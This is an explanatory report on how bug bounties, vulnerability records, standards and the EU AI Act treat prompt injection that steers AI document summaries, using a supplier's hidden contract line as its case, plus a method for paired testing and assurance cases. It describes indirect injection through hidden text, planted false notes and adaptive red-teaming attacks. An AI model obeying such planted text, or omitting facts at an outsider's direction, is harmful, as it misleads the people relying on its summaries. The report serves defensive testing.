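By 2024, influencing what another user reads was enough for a Critical rating only if the attacker had poisoned the model. One plausible reason is that a poisoned model can mislead every user until the vendor replaces it, whereas a hidden line in a file affects only answers that draw on that file. Another is that poisoning involves tampering with something the vendor is supposed to protect, such as its training data, while a supplier who hides a line in a file only uses the upload link as intended.

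The first reason is weaker for a shared library, because the supplier's false note about the notice period can mislead any employee who asks about that period for as long as the note stays there. Microsoft limits poisoning to the training phase, so the note does not count as poisoning. If the same false statement had entered a model's training data and the model had repeated it to the same employee, the flaw could have been rated Critical. The note might not count as injection either, because Microsoft defines that as injecting instructions.

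Microsoft later renamed the table to include "Content Classifications". As of May 2026, the rules of its AI bounty programme exclude content-related issues as that table defines them. Microsoft also excludes injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. The second exclusion might not apply to the supplier's line, which harms the buyer, but the first would. Under the separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft does not normally pay for reports of content that appears inaccurate or factually incorrect. These rules decide only payment, so researchers can still report such content and Microsoft may still act on it.

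### Google's October 2025 rules

Google opened a bounty programme dedicated to its AI products in October 2025. In the announcement, *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) ask people to report content-based safety concerns through each product's feedback function. They say this function records details, such as the model version and the user's context, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

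Google's announcement of its AI bug bounty programme does not mention prompt injection, and press accounts of the rules differ. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks (requests that get a model to break its own safety rules) and alignment issues are out of scope. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists prompt injection as covered, and quotes Google as sending "jailbreaks and alignment issues" to product feedback. According to heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*, the programme accepts injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account. None of the three articles distinguishes direct from indirect injection.

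The press accounts are consistent if Google judges a vulnerability report by the attack's effect and ignores the technique. SecurityWeek lists in-scope effects that include changing a victim's account or data, leaking sensitive information, and persistently manipulating a victim's AI environment. An injection would then qualify if it had one of these effects, but not if it only produced a bad answer. This is an inference from the press accounts, and Google may treat particular cases differently.

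On this reading, Google would pay nothing for a report of a hidden line that removed clause 14 from an on-screen summary. If the same line caused the software to save a false expiry date in the customer's records, it would have changed the victim's data. Google pays up to $20,000 for that in its flagship products, which include the core Workspace applications. TechRadar quotes a further condition that the change must have "a clear security impact". An instruction that planted a lasting preference in an assistant's memory might also qualify. Google would therefore be more likely to accept a report of a steered output once the system had saved that output, which is also when it becomes harder to correct.

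Google's earlier rules did not have the asymmetry in Microsoft's table. Under the criteria in Google (2023), manipulating a model's training data was in scope only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data. False output alone was out of scope, whether it came from poisoned training data or injected text.

Most smaller vendors have no detailed rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of cases, harmful or unsafe outputs in 45%, and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) in 17%. The last three figures can only apply to the minority of companies whose policies discuss AI. They still suggest that whether a vendor accepts the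 employee's report could depend on its title. A vendor is much more likely to accept "a supplier's file injected an instruction" than "the assistant left out a clause", although both describe the same summary.

### Should a steered answer count as a vulnerability?

The first argument for excluding steered answers is that they can occur without anyone breaking an access rule, as in the contract example. Security teams usually look for a boundary that someone crossed without permission.

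A vendor also cannot fix the problem once and close the report. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons in 2024 for excluding jailbreaks: they usually affect only the user's own session, it is hard to tell when two are the same, and any model may have an infinite number. Google also said that reports are difficult to reproduce. If a behaviour does not recur, its staff cannot tell whether the report is wrong, they are testing it badly, or the behaviour occurs only once in a hundred attempts.

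Finally, preventing manipulated outputs may require a different team from the one that fixes other vulnerabilities. A security engineer can repair a faulty permission check, but getting a model to ignore instructions in contracts may require new training data and tests across many kinds of file.

These are good reasons not to pay a bounty for every wrong answer, but they are weaker when one party's text has changed what another party is told. Google's first reason for excluding jailbreaks does not apply to the supplier, whose text affects someone else's session. The hidden line also crossed a boundary that the access argument does not cover, because the supplier had no authority over the buyer's summary. Document systems do not currently enforce that boundary, so the vendor's logs show no violation.

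A flaw can deserve attention even if it has no complete fix, because some ways of delivering an injection have specific remedies. For example, a vendor can stop its text extraction from passing on white-on-white text without solving prompt injection in general. Google once provided for such problems in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", which is often inherent in a useful feature and needs protections against exploitation at scale. Steering a model through uploaded files closely matches the description of an abuse risk.

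A vendor could reasonably ask for more evidence than it does for an ordinary software bug. The employee might have to compare repeated runs with and without the hidden line, and show that the supplier's text consistently changed a fact that mattered to the buyer. Those conditions would exclude most random errors but not the contract case. Some programmes already rate steering itself. For example, 0DIN, a bounty programme for generative AI, rates the severity of prompt injection from Low to High, and its definition includes instructions hidden in external data sources.

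### What public vulnerability records show

Customers learn of many software flaws from two public catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes types of weakness, and the CVE system numbers each known flaw in a particular product. Vendors write many of the CVE records for their own products, so what customers can look up depends largely on what vendors count as a vulnerability.

The catalogue entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427. As reproduced in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, it applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. This covers the hidden line in the contract but not the supplier's false note, which contains no instruction. The entry recommends marking user input as untrusted, monitoring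 outputs with separate software, and running each test several times because models' answers vary.

In August 2026 HCL Software published CVE-2026-21832, one of the records filed under CWE-1427, for its AI platform AION. Indirect prompt injection could put HTML into the output that AION displays, so users might see markup chosen by an outsider. HCL scored the flaw 4.3 out of 10, with a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity.

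HCL used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which defines integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information. By that definition, an outsider who puts content into another user's answer has affected integrity. HCL's score is defensible only if "information" means the data AION stores, which the injection apparently did not change. One vendor's score does not establish a general practice, and GCVE's page lists nine other records, all scored as having some effect on integrity. But in most of them, the attacker could run code, steal credentials or take over an agent's commands.

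Of the nine records, the one closest to a document system concerns nnU-Net, a medical imaging tool whose developers used an AI agent to sort incoming problem reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and its title and text went straight into the agent's prompt. A crafted report could steer the agent, which had permission to comment on the report and change its labels. The record scores the flaw 7.2 and rates its impact on integrity as low. A supplier who gets an assistant to mislabel a contract would be doing something similar.

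Microsoft's vulnerability records also cover more than its severity table might suggest. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) describes CVE-2026-26133, in which hidden instructions in files or emails could manipulate Copilot's summaries and lead users into harmful actions. The flaw scored 7.1, with a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity. Microsoft's record for CVE-2026-42895 classes a command injection in Copilot as "tampering". So a flaw that lets an attacker manipulate summaries can get a CVE number, at least if it could also expose data or help the attacker trick the user.

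The contract summary exposes no data, so its score would depend entirely on how the scorer rates integrity. For a flaw confined to one component, CVSS 3.1 adds a figure for how easy the attack is to a figure for its impact:

score = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI + 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The first four variables stand for the attack's route, complexity, required privileges and need for user interaction. C, I and A stand for the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The result is rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10, and it is zero if there is no impact at all. With the same four access settings as the Copilot flaw, the first part is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 2.84. Setting C and A to zero leaves three possible scores:

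| Rating for integrity | Value of I | Score for the contract summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0.22 | 4.3 |
| High | 0.56 | 6.5 |

A scorer who follows HCL's reasoning would give a severity of zero to the summary that made the buyer miss the chance to cancel a three-year renewal. CVSS allows a High rating when an attacker can alter only some data but the consequence is direct and serious, and the missed cancellation might meet that test. But CVSS measures harm to the affected software component, so a scorer could object that the harm fell on the buyer's business.

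Buyers who watch for CVE notices are therefore much more likely to hear about flaws that leak data or run code than about flaws that make summaries omit clauses. If an assistant has no CVE notice, that is little evidence that suppliers cannot steer it. Scoring may improve, since OWASP is drafting a separate severity score for AI agents that covers risks including tool misuse and manipulation of an agent's memory and context.

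### Standards that ask for accurate output

A buyer could also rely on standards, which specify what an organisation must do or be able to show. The closest match to output integrity is in SOC 2, an auditor's report that assesses a service company's controls against criteria written by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). The processing integrity criteria require a system's processing to be complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, with controls over inputs, outputs and stored data.

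Under SOC 2's processing integrity criteria, the auditor judges completeness and accuracy against the company's own objectives and specifications. If the vendor promises only "an AI-generated summary, which may contain errors", a summary that omits clause 14 meets the specification. If it promises to list every renewal clause in a signed contract, the auditor can test that promise. SOC 2 reports always cover security, but processing integrity is optional, so a vendor can truthfully advertise a report that doesn't cover the accuracy of its outputs. Buyers should check which criteria the report includes.

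ISO 15489, the records management standard, predates these assistants and contains nothing specific to them. It requires a reliable record to be a full and accurate account, which applies to a saved AI summary as it does to a typed memo. An organisation that files AI summaries as records therefore needs some basis for trusting them, though the standard does not specify a test. An answer that someone reads on a screen and never saves is not a record unless the organisation decides to capture it, so the standard does not cover many of the answers employees act on.

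ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to set a policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, and keep reviewing the results. An annex lists reference controls on subjects such as validation, event logs and data provenance, and the organisation must justify omitting any of them. If the buyer identifies steering by suppliers as a risk, it must decide how to treat that risk and check whether the treatment works.

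A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an auditor found an AI management system in place. The standard sets no maximum error rate for summaries, so two certified vendors could have very different error rates. The certificate may also cover only part of a company, so a buyer needs to check that it covers the AI assistant being bought.

### Guidance that names the attack

Security guidance covers the other half of the problem. It describes prompt injection in detail but rarely requires a particular standard of accuracy.

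NIST's taxonomy of attacks, unlike HCL's record, treats a manipulated summary as a violation of integrity, but it is a reference work and imposes no duties. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary too. In it, NIST asks organisations to identify, measure and manage risks, and lists validity, reliability and security among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. A companion profile for generative AI (2024) covers prompt injection under information security and made-up content separately, under "confabulation". Its suggested actions include checking the sources and citations in a model's outputs.

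That separation could cause problems when a supplier induces the assistant to omit something, because the omission is a content error with a security cause. If a buyer assigns injection to its security team and factual errors to the department using the assistant, the security team may test only for leaks and the department only for random mistakes. Someone has to be responsible for mistakes that an outsider causes.

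OWASP's 2025 list makes a similar division. It ranks prompt injection first and has separate entries for misinformation and for vector and embedding weaknesses, which include poisoned retrieval data. The supplier's hidden line and false note would therefore fall under different entries, though both mislead the employee about the contract. OWASP offers advice on each entry but does not certify anyone. Vendors still use the list as a reference. For example, TechInformed reports that Microsoft's playbook for detecting prompt abuse refers readers to it.

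The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025, now available as the European standard EN 304 223. It sets out 13 principles covering a system from design to disposal, and gives separate duties to developers and operators. Two provisions directly concern outputs. Developers should make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for, and operators should analyse logs to check that the model still produces the outputs they want. The second would help only if the buyer had defined what it wanted, because a fluent summary that omits clause 14 looks normal in a log.

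Vendors' guidance for agents mostly concerns what the software does. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) identifies rogue actions and disclosure of sensitive data as two key risks. An unfaithful summary is neither of these, although it may cause a person to take the wrong action.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Of the instruments covered here, only Article 15 of the EU's AI Act creates a legal duty concerning outputs. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to "alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities".

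The word "outputs" makes this broader than Microsoft's or Google's bounty rules, because it does not require the attacker to steal data or perform an action. The article does not mention prompt injection, but it calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model make mistakes and against poisoned training data.

Two phrases leave room for dispute over the contract. The supplier was authorised to upload the file, so a vendor might argue that the supplier was not an "unauthorised third party". But permission to submit a contract probably does not include permission to edit the buyer's summary of it. A vendor might also cite the industry's own classifications to argue that the supplier exploited no "system vulnerability", though it would be odd if a company could narrow its legal duty for a problem by classifying it as a content problem.

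Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. Most of these are either used in areas listed in the Act's Annex III or form part of products already subject to EU safety law. Annex III includes recruitment, access to education, eligibility for public benefits, and help for courts in researching facts and law. A tool that screens CVs in a document system could therefore be high-risk, but an assistant that summarises a supplier's contract for a purchasing department almost certainly is not.

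Even within the Annex III areas, Article 6 exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. Some examples in the Act's preamble closely resemble document management, including turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and indexing and searching files. A vendor might therefore regard its extraction and labelling features as exempt even in a hiring department. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, as a tool that scores applicants normally would.

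An assistant's risk category can change with its use. Suppose a vendor sells an assistant for general summaries and the buyer's personnel department adapts it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 15. The buyer would then have to ensure that applicants could not steer the rankings, possibly without access to the model's internals.

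The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The December 2027 date applies to a document tool used in recruitment or benefits decisions.

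The table applies each instrument to outputs that an outsider has steered.

| Instrument | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's ratings | Injection that leaks data or performs privileged actions; poisoned models | Injection that changes only what an answer says |
| Google's bounty | Attacks that change a victim's account, data or lasting AI settings | A wrong answer on the screen |
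| CWE and CVE records | Injected instructions, if someone files a record | Planted content; whether a changed answer affects integrity |
| SOC 2 processing integrity | Complete and accurate processing, if the report includes it | What the vendor has promised a summary will contain |
| ISO 15489 | Summaries that the organisation keeps as records | How to check them; answers nobody saves |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The process for finding and treating AI risks | How accurate or resistant to steering an output must be |
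| NIST's guidance | The attack, its effects and ways to manage the risk | Any binding requirement |
| ETSI's baseline | Security over the system's life, including checks on outputs | Which outputs count as correct |
| OWASP's list | Injection, poisoned retrieval and misinformation, under separate entries | Any certification or pass mark |
| Article 15 | Accuracy and resistance to altered outputs in high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Ordinary contract summaries |

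## Testing a tool and building its assurance case

An ordinary contract assistant falls outside the EU's legal duty on accuracy, and none of the standards sets a minimum level of resistance to steering. The buyer therefore has to decide what evidence would be enough. An assurance case sets out that decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers have long written such cases for railways, aircraft and other systems whose failures can kill people.

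An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the model receives no text that a reader of the page cannot see". The evidence might be results from 200 test files. The argument explains why those results support the claim, which in this example depends on the test files resembling the ones suppliers upload. If all 200 came from the buyer's own word processor, they are weak evidence about scans. People often draw the structure in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram of linked boxes, though a table also works. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), most methods that use language models to write assurance cases use this notation.

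### The top claim

"The assistant is secure against prompt injection" is a poor top claim because nobody could say which test result would refute it. The buyer could first list the terms that matter in its contracts, such as renewal, price, termination, liability and exclusivity, and then claim the following:

- When purchasing staff use the standard request to summarise a signed supplier contract of up to 60 pages, the summary omits or misstates each listed term in at most 5% of cases.
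- Text from anyone outside the company raises that rate by at most 2 percentage points.
- No summary that someone produced with a different request can enter the contract register as a neutral summary.
- If steering occurs, staff can find and correct every saved copy within two working days.

This claim specifies the task, the users, the people who can supply text and the tolerable error. It does not cover drafting letters or ranking job applicants, so the buyer would need a new assurance case before using the tool for either.

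The buyer has to choose the pass marks. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, explains in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) that no single pass mark can suit every application. It advises organisations to set thresholds before testing and to document the evidence for any later change, so that nobody quietly lowers a threshold to get a pass. It also warns that an application with 99% accuracy may still be unacceptable if the failures in the other 1% are critical.

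### Sub-claims and what would defeat them

The top claim depends on what happens at each stage between a supplier's upload and the buyer's decision.

| Stage | Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text entry | The buyer knows every route by which outsiders' text reaches the model | A list of upload links, mailboxes, forms and connectors, with a harmless marked file sent through each | A marked file arrives by a route missing from the list |
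| Extraction | The model receives only text visible on the page | Comparisons of page images with extracted text, for every file type | Hidden text from one test file appears in the prompt |
| Retrieval | Questions about contract terms always bring up the signed contract | Logs of retrieved passages for several wordings of each question, with and without a false note | The note displaces clause 14, or the user may not open the contract |
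| Generation | Planted text adds at most 2 points to the error rate for each term | Paired tests, described below | A larger difference, or success by testers who adapt their text |
| Display | The application runs no code from an output and loads nothing from outside servers | Test outputs that contain links, images and HTML | An image loads from an address that an outsider chose |
| Saved outputs | Every value a model wrote carries a mark, and no workflow treats it as confirmed | Test contracts followed through each workflow and export | An export drops the mark |
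| Review | Reviewers catch the share of errors that the case assumes | Known errors slipped into routine reviews | Reviewers catch fewer |
| Correction | Staff can correct all saved copies within two working days | A timed exercise with a harmless test file | A copy turns up later that the search missed |

In assurance work, a defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or its support. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes eliminative argumentation, a method that builds confidence in a claim by working through its defeaters one at a time. For example, someone might object that all the test contracts were in English, although a third of the buyer's suppliers write in German. Repeating the tests on German contracts could settle the matter, but a statement from the vendor that its model handles German well would not.

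*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the rationale for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how badly it would damage the argument. This record matters most when the team dismisses a defeater, because a later reviewer can then check the reasoning. The paper also warns that superficial arguments and "confidence-inflating" defeaters can undermine a case. For example, a team could list many objections it knows it can answer and omit a harder one, such as the objection about German.

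The argument also has to explain how the stages combine. Suppose hidden text gets through extraction in 10% of attempts, and the model follows it in 20% of those. If the supplier's files are a random mix, the supplier succeeds in 2% of attempts. But a supplier who learns which file format gets hidden text through can use it every time and succeed in 20% of attempts. The case should therefore report how often the model follows hidden text that has got through extraction.

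### Running the same contract with and without planted text

A summary of an altered contract that omits clause 14 does not prove that the planted text caused the omission, because the model might have dropped the clause anyway. A paired test compares two versions of the same contract:

1. A contract specialist lists the material facts in each test contract before anyone runs the assistant.
2. The tester makes a copy of each contract and adds the planted text to it, changing nothing else.
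3. The tester uploads the two versions to separate test libraries through the link that suppliers use, so that the files go through the normal extraction and splitting.
4. The tester requests a summary of each version several times, alternating between them.
5. Someone who does not know which version produced a summary checks it against the list.

IMDA recommends a similar end-to-end procedure for indirect injection, in which testers put altered files into the sources an application reads and then make ordinary requests. Step 4 alternates clean and altered runs because the model may change during the test. If all the clean runs took place on Monday and all the altered runs on Tuesday, a model update on Monday night could explain any difference between them. *Decision Hijacking* (2026), which tested injection against a model that chooses from a fixed set of actions, mixed its conditions in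 this way. It also logged every exact request and response, and counted a run as a failure if the model's version did not match the expected one.

The tester has to list the facts a summary should contain before reading any summaries, because deciding what belongs in a summary is a separate task from noticing what is missing. *COVERAGE-TRACE* also draws this distinction. A tester who wrote the list afterwards could persuade themselves that a missing term had never mattered.

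A language model can do much of the scoring. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) gives a model the summary and a list of key facts, and asks it to answer yes or no for each fact and identify the supporting lines. The scoring model never reads the contract, so a hidden line can reach it only if the assistant copied that line into the summary. People should still check a sample of its scores.

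Suppose the buyer tests 50 contracts that each contain a renewal clause like clause 14, and requests 10 summaries of each version. These invented results follow:

| | Clean version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 500 | 500 |
| Summaries that omit the renewal term | 20 | 110 |
| Omission rate | 4% | 22% |

The planted text accounts for the difference of 18 percentage points, which far exceeds the 2-point limit for steering. The tool does meet the 5% limit for ordinary errors. About 20 of the 110 omissions would probably have happened without the planted text, but nobody can tell which ones.

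*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of injection detectors, similarly ran its target models on the original documents without the injection and subtracted the rate at which they still produced the attacker's result.

Adding any text to a file could change where the software splits it, so a useful control is a third version with a harmless sentence of the same length in the same place. COVERAGE-TRACE had a related problem, because its scores changed when a source was reworded without changing its meaning. If the harmless sentence produced omissions in 6% of runs, the meaning of the planted line would account for 16 of the 18 points, and the effect of adding any text would account for the other two.

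If all 1,000 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point figure would be about 14 to 22 points. But ten summaries of one contract tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, where all ten runs of a version always agree, the buyer has only 50 independent results for each version, and the interval widens to about 5 to 31 points, which is still entirely above the 2-point limit.

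A bootstrap gives a better estimate between these extremes. The software draws 50 contracts at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. It does this thousands of times to find how much the result varies. Decision Hijacking kept each case's clean and altered results paired in every draw, and the buyer should do the same.

McNemar's test is simpler if each version is run only once. It ignores contracts where both versions gave the same result. Suppose 10 contracts lost the renewal term only in the altered version and one lost it only in the clean version. If planted text made no difference, each of these 11 contracts would be equally likely to lose the term in either version, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.2% of the time.

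*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare one layer of defence with several. The improvement was too large to attribute to chance (p < 10⁻²⁵). The paper also describes a plan to have students and teachers judge whether its artificial prompts resemble real ones, which statistical significance cannot establish.

Decision Hijacking admitted a case to its repeated tests only if the model chose a safe action in at least three of five clean runs. The buyer could similarly exclude contracts whose clean summaries usually omit the renewal term. Excluding them makes the effect of planted text easier to measure, but it also removes the contracts on which the tool is already weakest. The assurance case should include results with and without these contracts.

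The ordinary omission rate of 4% may matter more to the buyer than the 18-point increase from planted text. If the buyer summarises 1,000 contracts with renewal clauses and 10 suppliers plant text, it should expect about 40 ordinary omissions and roughly two more from steering. But a supplier will choose a contract where the omission is profitable, and more suppliers may try if the first few succeed. The top claim therefore sets a separate limit for each rate.

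### False statements, tilt and slanted requests

A scorer can find omissions and misstated terms by comparing the summary with the specialist's list of material facts. The scorer must also check each statement in the summary for support on the visible pages of the contract to find insertions. A false price cap would fail this second check even though the specialist's list contains no such cap.

Neither check detects a summary that reports every term but describes the contract as "standard and low-risk". The buyer could show contract staff the clean and altered summaries of the same contract, in random order and without labels, and ask which deal seems safer. If the planted text had no effect, they should choose each version about half the time. If they chose the altered version in 70 of 100 independent comparisons, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 such tests.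 Where the assistant itself rates risk or ranks bids, the tester can compare the scores directly. IMDA describes a graded measure of how closely an output matches the attacker's aim, called the attack success value.

For planted content, the pair is two copies of a library, one of which also contains the supplier's false note. The tester asks about the notice period in several wordings. An answer passes if it gives 180 days, and the tester separately records whether it mentions the conflicting note.

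The buyer should also score usefulness in every test, because an assistant that refused to summarise any suspicious contract would have a low attack success rate but be of little use. IMDA suggests measuring performance on the intended task both with and without an attack. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, acknowledges that its live tests could not measure task performance, because a marker in a transcript does not show whether the agent completed the user's task.

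Tests of direct steering by employees need a different pass mark, because a slanted summary can be a legitimate private briefing. The tester asks for a summary that leaves out the renewal, then tries to file it in the contract register as a neutral summary. The software should reject the filing every time, so a single success is a fault to repair. The tester should also paste an altered contract into the chat box, because some defences treat anything a user types as trusted.

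### What a clean result supports

Suppose the vendor adds a required renewal field and a separate model call for each clause. The buyer then tests 300 different contracts, each with its own planted text and one run, and no summary omits the renewal term. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

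p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all 300 trials are clean, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is 0.99%. A higher rate would produce 300 clean results less than 5% of the time. The tool would therefore meet the 2-point limit, but only for attacks like those in the sample. If the tester wrote all 300 planted lines from one template, the result applies mostly to that template.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of the company's browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were independent, the same calculation would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at 2.3%. IMDA suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic. A tool that passes all 50 could still have a failure rate of up to 5.8%.

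Repeated runs can make a test look larger than it is. If the 300 trials were ten runs each of 30 contracts, and every run of a given contract gave the same result, the bound would be 9.5%. Bootstrapping does not help, because resampling results that contain no failures can never produce a failure. Cortex cautions that such a method can return a zero-width interval, which is not evidence that the uncertainty is zero.

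Even a success rate within the bound can produce failures in regular use. If each attempt to steer the model has probability *p* of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At 1% per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. Those attempts could come from one persistent supplier or from 100 suppliers who each try once.

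This formula also shows an error in a footnote to IMDA's guidance, which states that about 10,000 prompts would detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. That many prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

Real attack attempts are rarely independent. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor. In NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff tried each of five attack tasks 25 times against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

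| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within several attempts | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% within 25 | Nearly 100% |

All three results are lower than the figures in the last column, as Claude Opus 4.5's were, probably because the chance of success differs from attack to attack. NIST found large differences among the five tasks it averaged to get 57%. The buyer should also report results separately for each contract term and each position of the planted text. An average rise of 18 points could come from a rise of 90 points when the text is in an annex and none when it is anywhere else.

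### Why an attacker who adapts breaks the calculation

The upper bound of 1% assumes that future attacks will resemble a random draw from the tester's collection. A supplier who can practise on the same product instead keeps only the attacks that work. The supplier's success rate then depends on the best attack they can find, which may be far more effective than the average one in the test.

In NIST's tests, the strongest existing attack hijacked an AI agent in 11% of cases. NIST staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for that agent's model, using one set of tasks to write them and another to test them. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. It also worked in three other simulated settings, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the buyer's system.

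*LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports on a public contest in which teams tried to steer an email assistant. Teams that eventually beat a defence based on text classifiers averaged 89 failed submissions before their first success, with a standard deviation of 426. If every submission had the same independent chance of success, the standard deviation would also be about 89. The much larger spread shows that teams' chances differed widely or changed as they learned. A defence that used a language model as a judge took an average of 506 submissions to beat. These figures leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate how hard the attacks were for a typical team.

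Hundreds of submissions by one tester who adjusts the text each time are not hundreds of trials. Cortex counts the whole sequence as a single trial with a fixed budget. To estimate a rate, the buyer would have to recruit several testers who work separately. Suppose 20 testers each have 100 attempts, and three of them get the assistant to drop the renewal term. The observed rate is 15%. The Wilson interval, which Cortex uses for attack success rates, consists of the values of *p* that satisfy

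(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p) / N

where *p̂* is the observed rate, *N* the number of trials and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *N* at 20, it runs from 5% to 36%. That is a wide range for 2,000 attempts, and it still describes only testers of similar skill with the same budget.

Zero successful attacks is an unrealistic target for such a test. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack on every model, although some models were much more resistant than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was less common. The buyer's testers could therefore start with attacks known to work on strong models and adapt them to contracts.

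Results from one setting can also mislead in another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. A vendor's figures for the underlying model are useful background for the buyer's assurance case, but they cannot replace testing the contract tool with the tool's own extraction, prompt and search.

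### Published guidance and audits

IMDA's voluntary guidance is the most directly useful of the published documents because it covers planted files, repeated runs, thresholds and retesting. Its examples of a successful indirect injection are unintended disclosure, changed goals and unsafe actions. It treats inaccuracy and adversarial prompts as separate risks, so a buyer has to combine the two parts to test whether a supplier can cause an inaccurate summary.

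Most other guidance is more general or still in draft. NIST sought comments until March 2026 on a draft about automated benchmarks, and acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In a separate report, AI 800-3, it recommends statistical models that often give a more precise estimate of a test result's uncertainty. In August, NIST (2026) invited comments on another draft, which the American standards institute ANSI (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own AI assessments. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) explicitly excludes adversarial testing.

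*Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, by the testing company Resaro, is a detailed public audit of an assistant that answers from an organisation's documents. Resaro tested the travel assistant on Singapore Airlines' website with 2,800 questions, about two thirds of them fully synthetic. A language model split each answer and each reference answer into separate claims. A second step measured precision, the share of the assistant's claims that the reference supported, and recall, which measures omission directly because it is the share of the reference claims that the assistant included.

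Resaro varied the questions with misspellings and synonyms but did not test steering. It left out adversarial cases because the airline's safeguards already dealt with them. That omission was reasonable for an assistant that searches only curated internal databases, to which passengers cannot add files, but would not be for a document system that lets suppliers upload files.

Resaro also gave every claim equal weight and ran each question once, and it identified both as future work. Equal weight is a serious weakness for contracts, because a summary that always omits the renewal term but includes the other 19 of 20 listed facts still has 95% recall.

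The testing company Advai did use indirect injection, in text and images, against CheckMate, a volunteer service that checks suspicious WhatsApp messages. IMDA's account describes public test sets and 386 prompts that people wrote for the service, and concludes that the custom tests were essential for finding CheckMate's particular weaknesses. The account gives no success rates and does not mention paired runs. Neither audit shows how often an outsider's text makes a summary omit a material fact, though vendors and buyers may have run such tests privately.

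A buyer who hires a tester should ask for that measurement explicitly. The AI Verify Foundation, which runs a testing programme in Singapore, expects its technical partners to know the difference between testing a model and testing the application built on it.

### Changes that require a new test

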